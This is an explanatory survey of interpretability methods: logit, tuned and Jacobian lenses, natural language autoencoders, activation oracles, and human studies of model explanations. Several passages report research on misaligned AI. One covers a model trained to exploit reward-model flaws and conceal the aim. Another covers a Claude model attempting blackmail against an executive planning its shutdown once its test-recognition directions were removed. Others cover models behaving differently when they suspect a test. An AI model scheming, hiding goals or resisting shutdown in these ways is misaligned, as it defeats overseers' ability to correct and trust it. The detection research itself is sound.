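A transformer ends with an unembedding, which turns vectors into logits, the scores the model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to vectors from the middle layers too. This method, the logit lens, shows which word the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer, and it needs no labels or training.

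The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "red" and the second as the score for "blue". If a middle layer stores red in the second entry and later layers swap the entries, the middle layer's vector for red is (0, 1), which the logit lens decodes as "blue".

Real models may rotate, shift or stretch their representations from layer to layer, according to *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for a later tool. The resulting mismatch can grow with the number of layers between a vector and the output, so the logit lens is least reliable in early layers. It also fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes in its account of earlier work.

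Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer, they trained a matrix and a constant to convert the vector into the best possible guess at the model's final prediction. This corrects for the change of coordinates, but the lens can show the final answer too early and miss the intermediate steps. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, which displaced "Mars".

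### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026 Anthropic published a lens that corrects for the change of coordinates without training anything to guess the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They construct it as follows:

1. They run the model on a text and take the vector at one layer and position.
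2. They calculate how much a tiny change in each entry of that vector would change each entry of the final vector, at the same position and at every later one. These derivatives form a table called a Jacobian.
3. They average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data.

For layer ℓ, the result is a single matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all positions t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

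To read a new activation h, the software multiplies it by this matrix, applies the model's usual rescaling step and unembedding, and sorts the tokens by score:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

In the example with two colours, the later layers swap the two entries, so J_ℓ swaps them too. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens correctly outputs "red". The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

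The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects that appear only in particular texts. Suppose a small push towards "Mars" raises the score of "Mars" by 1 in all 1,000 texts, but raises the score of "red" by 1 only in the ten that discuss colours. The average effect is 1 for "Mars" and 0.01 for "red", so the lens lists "Mars". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses why this average is close to the best possible reading, but treats it as an approximation that nonlinear behaviour can bias.

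The lens takes fewer resources to build than a dictionary of features. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten texts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. It also depends less on chance, because it doesn't require a training run that starts from random numbers. Elie reports in *J-space, open models* that two lenses fitted separately to the same model had nearly identical geometry, with a similarity of about 0.997, although averaging over a different kind of text changes the lens. An AI model ran most of Elie's experiments, so these results need confirmation.

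Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the request "Count to five and introspect deeply." While the model writes out the numbers, the lens lists words about the task, such as "counting", and words that track its progress, such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" are also near the top of the list and fit the second half of the request. In the last few layers, these words give way to the token the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues compare the directions behind such words to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that the results don't settle whether Claude is conscious.

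### Swapping one word for another

Even if the listed words fit, they could be a by-product of the calculation. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* says a method like this also needs evidence that the representation has a causal role and that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues tested both by swapping words.

The lens assigns each token a direction in the stream. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along each direction, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, randomly chosen swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude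 Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 does seem to work out the animal, spider, before the answer, 8. Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers directly. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present.

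Another experiment suggests that probes may find much that a model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken step in 90 questions, using differences between average activations. They split each probe's direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of cases. Swapping the larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the lens part.

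A word the lens finds may be irrelevant to the task. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language. When it was asked for a famous author in that language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

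### Comparing the lenses

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts to compare the three lenses. They knew the intermediate step for each prompt in advance, such as the correct spelling for a misspelled sentence or the planned rhyme for a couplet. They scored each lens by how high the right word ranked in its lists.

The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step facts and on passages that evoke an idea without naming it, and substantially on the rest. The tuned lens came last. Removing the direction that the Jacobian lens found disturbed answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the direction that either of the other lenses found.

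The order is reversed for predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens first and the Jacobian lens last. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why the two aims conflict. A trained map learns what usually follows when "basketball" is present, including associations that later layers have not yet computed. A derivative measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of "basketball", too little to trigger that further processing.

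*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the harshest criticism of the Jacobian lens, was written by a self-described beginner. It found that the logit lens predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers tested of the small GPT-2 and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Readers of the original paper would expect this. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is more surprising because it averages over effects on later positions. But the test did not look for intermediate steps, and the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2. The result is a reason not to rely on the Jacobian lens in very small models, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

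Nanda and two collaborators tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and consider the core claims replicated. They reproduced the results for misspelled words and for prompts in other languages, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to experimental error or to a weaker model.

For the two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the experiment couldn't show that the intermediate step came first. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may have such closely related directions that changing one partly changes the other.

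### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can only show concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two entries that the reader has to combine. Concepts that no single word expresses may not show up at all. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues found that this phrase and three similar ones tend to appear in the lens when a sentence is ambiguous, as in a pun or a crossword clue. A model with an English vocabulary might contain the same concept but have no token that could reveal it.

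A list doesn't show how its words relate, either. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a story in which eight people run from a spider. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions.

The list can omit information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The lens directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, so the list omits most of what the stream holds.

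Because a vocabulary has over a hundred thousand tokens, a few will seem relevant by chance. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, guards against this much as a control task does. It counts how often the concept from an agent's original premise reaches the top 100 tokens and subtracts how often an unrelated control concept does. The agents that gave in still represented their original premise by this measure.

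### Clearer readings from early layers

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens mostly lists fragments and unrelated words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is informative from about 38% to 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the early layers contain nothing a word could express or the lens fails to read what is there.

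*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the J-lens causes at least part of the problem. Its derivatives pass backwards through every later layer, so errors can build up. The R-lens replaces some of these derivatives with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards through a network. One rule covers products, which occur in every gated neuron. If both factors are 3, the output is 9. Multiplying each factor by its derivative and adding the results gives 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18, twice the output. The rule halves the credit for each factor, so the total is 9.

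In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't list it until layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th at that layer. Removing the R-lens directions also usually harmed the answers more than removing the Jacobian lens directions, so the early words aren't just associations with no effect on the answers. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none. Most of these concepts eventually appear in the Jacobian lens, so the R-lens is more useful for tracing when a step happens than for detecting whether it happens.

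Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another version, the J++ lens. Some positions in a text produce very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. To address this, the J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no reason. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, though they present the work as preliminary.

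### Searching for unstated goals

Like a sparse autoencoder, the lens can find things nobody thought to probe for. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from flawed scoring systems and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't find them. Nanda is impressed by the result, but warns that such training can make one subject unusually prominent in a model, which would make the aim easier to find than one that arose naturally.

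In another test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. Nanda thinks recognising the test probably had some effect, but that a more mundane explanation could account for part of the result. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write words like "test" in its reasoning, and what it writes affects what it does next.

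Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends using it to suggest explanations, which other methods have to confirm. Using its word lists as an automatic alarm is harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readings from the start of a model's reply to predict whether the reply would contain a particular marker. With a word list from Anthropic, the median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer list raised the median to 0.717, but the AUC ranged from 0.516 to 0.821 across the sets.

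## Describing activations in sentences

Several newer methods have a language model write sentences about an activation. Sentences can express claims that a lens's list of words can't, such as that a poem is about to end on "rabbit". But these sentences can be false even when they are fluent.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The best-known of these methods is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The other two, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, learn to translate:

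1. The target reads a text, and the software stores the residual stream vector at one token in one layer, rescaled to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the vector itself inserted where a token's vector would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads these passages, without seeing the original vector, and produces a vector of its own.
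4. The software computes the squared distance between the two vectors. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make this distance smaller, and gives the verbalizer a higher reward the smaller it is.

Suppose the original vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbalizer writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from "a poem about a rabbit" and (1, 0) from "a recipe". Their squared distances from the original are 0.08 and 0.8, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first.

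An untrained copy writes nonsense at step 2, because it has never received a vector from a late layer in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The rebuilt vectors account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60–80% after the full training.

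### What the training rewards

The verbalizer's reward depends on how well its text helps the reconstructor tell one activation from another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from its style keep the descriptions in English.

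The two copies could still develop a private code within normal-looking English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the input text. It sometimes quotes a sentence, but it can't copy everything, because its descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

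*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that even perfectly reconstructing an activation from its description would show only that the description identifies the activation. A shelf mark identifies a book in the same way, without describing its contents. As with a probe, researchers have to change the activation to find out what it does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edited description to change how Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the original descriptions suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse"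 or "house" about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences.

In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the activation's description, and adding the vector produced by that edit, made the model more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may just be responding to it as it would to a changed prompt. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but it doesn't settle whether to call it a belief.

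### Readers that answer questions

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations. In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model has a conversation while following an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. A second model receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model writes the instructions, questions and answers.

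Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task that needs no labels, in which the model predicts the tokens just before or after the activations it receives. They call the trained model an activation oracle.

| | NLA | LatentQA | Activation oracle |
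|---|---|---|---|
| Training material | Texts, with model-written summaries for the warm start | Activations with questions and known answers | The same, plus yes-or-no tasks and nearby text to predict |
| What the user gets | A description nobody has to prompt with a question | An answer | An answer |
| Main score | How close the rebuilt vector is | Share of correct answers | Share of secrets found in specially trained models |

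The main test of the oracles used models that conceal information. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses internals. On models that follow a secret instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. The oracle was not trained on activations from such models.

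An oracle answers even when it has little information, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, and the question may suggest a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests where an oracle could not improve its answers by repeating nearby text. The oracles did no better than chance, or barely better, on all three. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the tests, reports an AUC of only 0.55 for predicting which of two answers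 a model was about to give.

An oracle's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that it is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts present in an activation that an oracle fails to put into words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce invented answers. A model writes out an activation's content without seeing the question, so the question's wording can't influence the text.

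An NLA doesn't take a question as input either, which helps when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

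### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to hide something and measure how often an investigator finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 faults in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these faults, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason.

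The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented faults in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for something such as a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

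This is a clear improvement, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. They also benefited from the researchers' choice of layer, which was where earlier work on the same model had located a related feature. An auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't choose a layer this way. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them. The successful NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held traces of the invented documents, and part of the answer may have come from those traces rather than from the activations. When the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and adding the NLA didn't help.

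### Signs that a model suspects a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent this suspicion without writing it. To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They counted the model as aware of a test if another model judged that at least one of the 50 descriptions indicated this.

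By this measure, Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. The figure was under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. It was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The 26% depends heavily on the counting rule, which counts a response if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning one, about 26% of responses would be counted. The figure therefore doesn't measure how confident the model was. But the researchers applied the same rule to the real conversations, so the rule can't explain the difference between the two rates.

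Further experiments support the measure. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations where the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" also moved the rate in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. The objection seems fair for SWE-bench, which some descriptions mention by name, because a model can recognise a familiar benchmark's format without concluding that someone is testing it.

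The method can also miss suspicion that the model expresses in writing. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage, and the NLA detected no suspicion even at tokens right next to it.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often include things that aren't in the text. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Many of the false claims are close to the truth. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle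 that the passage didn't mention.

Anthropic therefore reads descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims. Its researchers also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which they found are more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any one claim.

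These checks have only been tried on claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. They may not work as well for claims about what the model intends or suspects, so the researchers look for support for those claims from another method. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account.

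### Whose knowledge the text expresses

A model that describes activations can draw on facts it learned in its own training. If it detects from an activation that the text mentions the United States, it can answer that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the target model represented that fact.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about facts such as currencies and athletes' sports. A reader trained on LatentQA's data answered 64% of them correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the text and the question also scored 64%, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

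They then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and games. The LatentQA reader, which had not seen the biographies, scored zero on every kind of question about them. In the reverse experiment, only the reader had learned such biographies. It answered 12–45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, although the target had no such knowledge to read.

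Later tests are more favourable. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with invented people who had ordinary tastes, such as liking pizza. Their oracles found the right answer about 14% of the time in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, processed the same text. An NLA trained on the original model gave three different answers. Since the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

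In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that descriptions of activations can contain information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

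The warm start is another possible source of plausible but false statements, because Claude's guesses teach the verbalizer what a description looks like. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude for false guesses instead. The resulting NLA accounted for 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant error rate in their larger models, so this decline may not be general. The experiment with false guesses still shows that a good reconstruction is very weak evidence that the description is true.

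False descriptions can work this well partly because they still contain useful clues. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and an NLA trained only on the part about the last token reached 67%. But training removed material that carried no information. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. It took up some of the limited space without helping the reconstructor, whereas a false statement that varies with the text can help.

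### Predicting the effect of a change

A description can be accurate without explaining why the model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions help to predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was given code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. With the two parameters renamed a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

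An AI agent read transcripts like this one and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. Across the settings tested on Gemma, the tools changed its AUC by −0.012 to +0.004. Several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs, which makes the negative result more credible.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. jaisood similarly reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that NLAs can mention an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome.

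Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better in auditing games because a secret that researchers have trained into a model isn't in the prompt, so it stands out in the description. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, and the description mentions it along with many other things.

They also question how much NLAs help people come up with new explanations. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of the behaviour in four of Anthropic's published cases, including the replies in Russian and the planned rhyme. In at least 60% of attempts, a model's first three guesses included the explanation the NLA had suggested. An NLA could still help an auditor scan many conversations for surprises, which this test didn't measure.

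### Cost and attempts to improve the method

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the stage after the warm start took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

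Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens, so that one description covers a whole passage. This helped detect when a model had made up a record without admitting it, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one position and averaging diluted them.

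They also had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but adding it for only the last 50 steps made them substantially more accurate. Training for longer doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

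## What people understand when they are shown internals

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of activations help an AI agent predict what a language model will do. Researchers have been running similar tests with people for longer, mostly on much simpler internals such as regression coefficients and small decision trees.

### What a study can measure

The flat model, price = 20,000 + 3,000 × area − 500 × age, is small enough to show in full. To find out whether someone understands it, an experimenter could ask them to:

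- predict the model's price for a flat of 50 square metres that is 20 years old (160,000)
- work out how the prediction changes if the flat is 10 square metres larger (it rises by 30,000)
- notice when the prediction is badly wrong, for instance because the flat has no kitchen
- estimate what a flat will really sell for, relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong
- rate how well they understand the model

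A person can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Someone who has memorised the equation can reproduce every prediction, including the one for the flat without a kitchen, without noticing a problem. People's ratings of their own understanding are especially unreliable. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies with human participants and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did when tested.

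### Apartment prices with two or eight coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on coefficients, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They recruited 3,800 people online in the United States for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some people got predictions from a model that used only floor area and number of bathrooms, while others got them from a model that used all eight facts. The two models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients and half did not. In the first experiment, a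 fifth group had no model.

The two-variable model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The 1,250 participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw two coefficients were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight were the worst, even compared with people who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this second comparison, but they found the same result when they repeated the experiment. Eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head, and the coefficient for the total number of rooms may have looked like a mistake because it was negative. It was negative to account for the correlation between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and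 bathrooms.

Seeing the coefficients did not make people follow the model more. On the ten ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about equally far from the model's predictions whether they saw two coefficients or an opaque model with eight variables. They would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. People who saw two coefficients reported being more confident in the model's predictions by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

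### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Someone who understands the model should easily spot this.

People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who didn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. The two groups departed from the model's prediction by similar amounts for the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms.

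In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This makes it possible to measure how much weight a person gives to the model:

weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves halfway, to $900,000, the weight is 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw two coefficients and people who saw an opaque model with eight variables. This time, the people who saw coefficients were also no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

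Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had too much information to take in and overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because they were busy with the coefficients. Making an estimate first would have forced them to look at the apartment. Another possible cause was that people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen in the first two experiments, so those who could simulate the model well were looking at a number that was too high.

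The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask for this guess. Half the participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. There was no significant difference between people who saw the coefficients and those who didn't when the warning was shown.

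This fits the idea of overload, but a warning points people to what they missed, whatever the cause. A pilot study suggests another explanation. Participants who had seen the two coefficients estimated a new apartment's price close to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction. They had probably learned the model's rule of $350,000 per bathroom, which would give them less reason to object to its result.

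The researchers themselves had used the coefficients to find the model's weak point. They saw that it would overprice extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. So the coefficients helped people find errors only when they were looking for them.

### Trying out inputs

People can also learn about a model in simpler ways than viewing its internals, such as changing its inputs and watching its output. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches using a linear model that sorts graduate school applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some of the 199 participants saw a bar chart of how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision. Some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. Others had both, or neither.

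Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Most people would guess that better grades help, regardless of what they had learned about the model, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some variables and asked what raising their values would do.

| What participants could use | Average number of right answers out of 12 | Minutes spent beyond the control group |
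|---|---|---|
| A list of the variables (control group) | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed examples without the workings | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed examples with the workings | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable examples without the workings | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable examples with the workings | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Showing people the model's workings added about one right answer, and letting them change the inputs added about two. People who could experiment with a model whose workings were hidden did better than people who saw the workings on fixed examples. They also spent longer on the task, which may explain some of their advantage.

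Seeing the model's workings improved people's answers but did not make them feel that they understood it better. Rong and colleagues found the opposite pattern overall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the model was. Trust was about the same in all five groups. Some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine deciding on admissions at all, an objection that knowing how the machine works does not address.

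### Readable models against opaque ones

The participants in these experiments were members of the public. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited people from fields where such models might be used. The 168 who worked in schools saw models that predict which students will fail, and the 168 from the property rental industry saw models that predict whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one readable model, either a tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, with or without SHAP values.

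Participants predicted the output for one student or house and named the variable that mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did about as well with the opaque models as with the readable ones, and found the readable ones more confusing. They did worst at naming the most important variable when shown the tree. Many picked the variable at the top, which is not necessarily the most important one.

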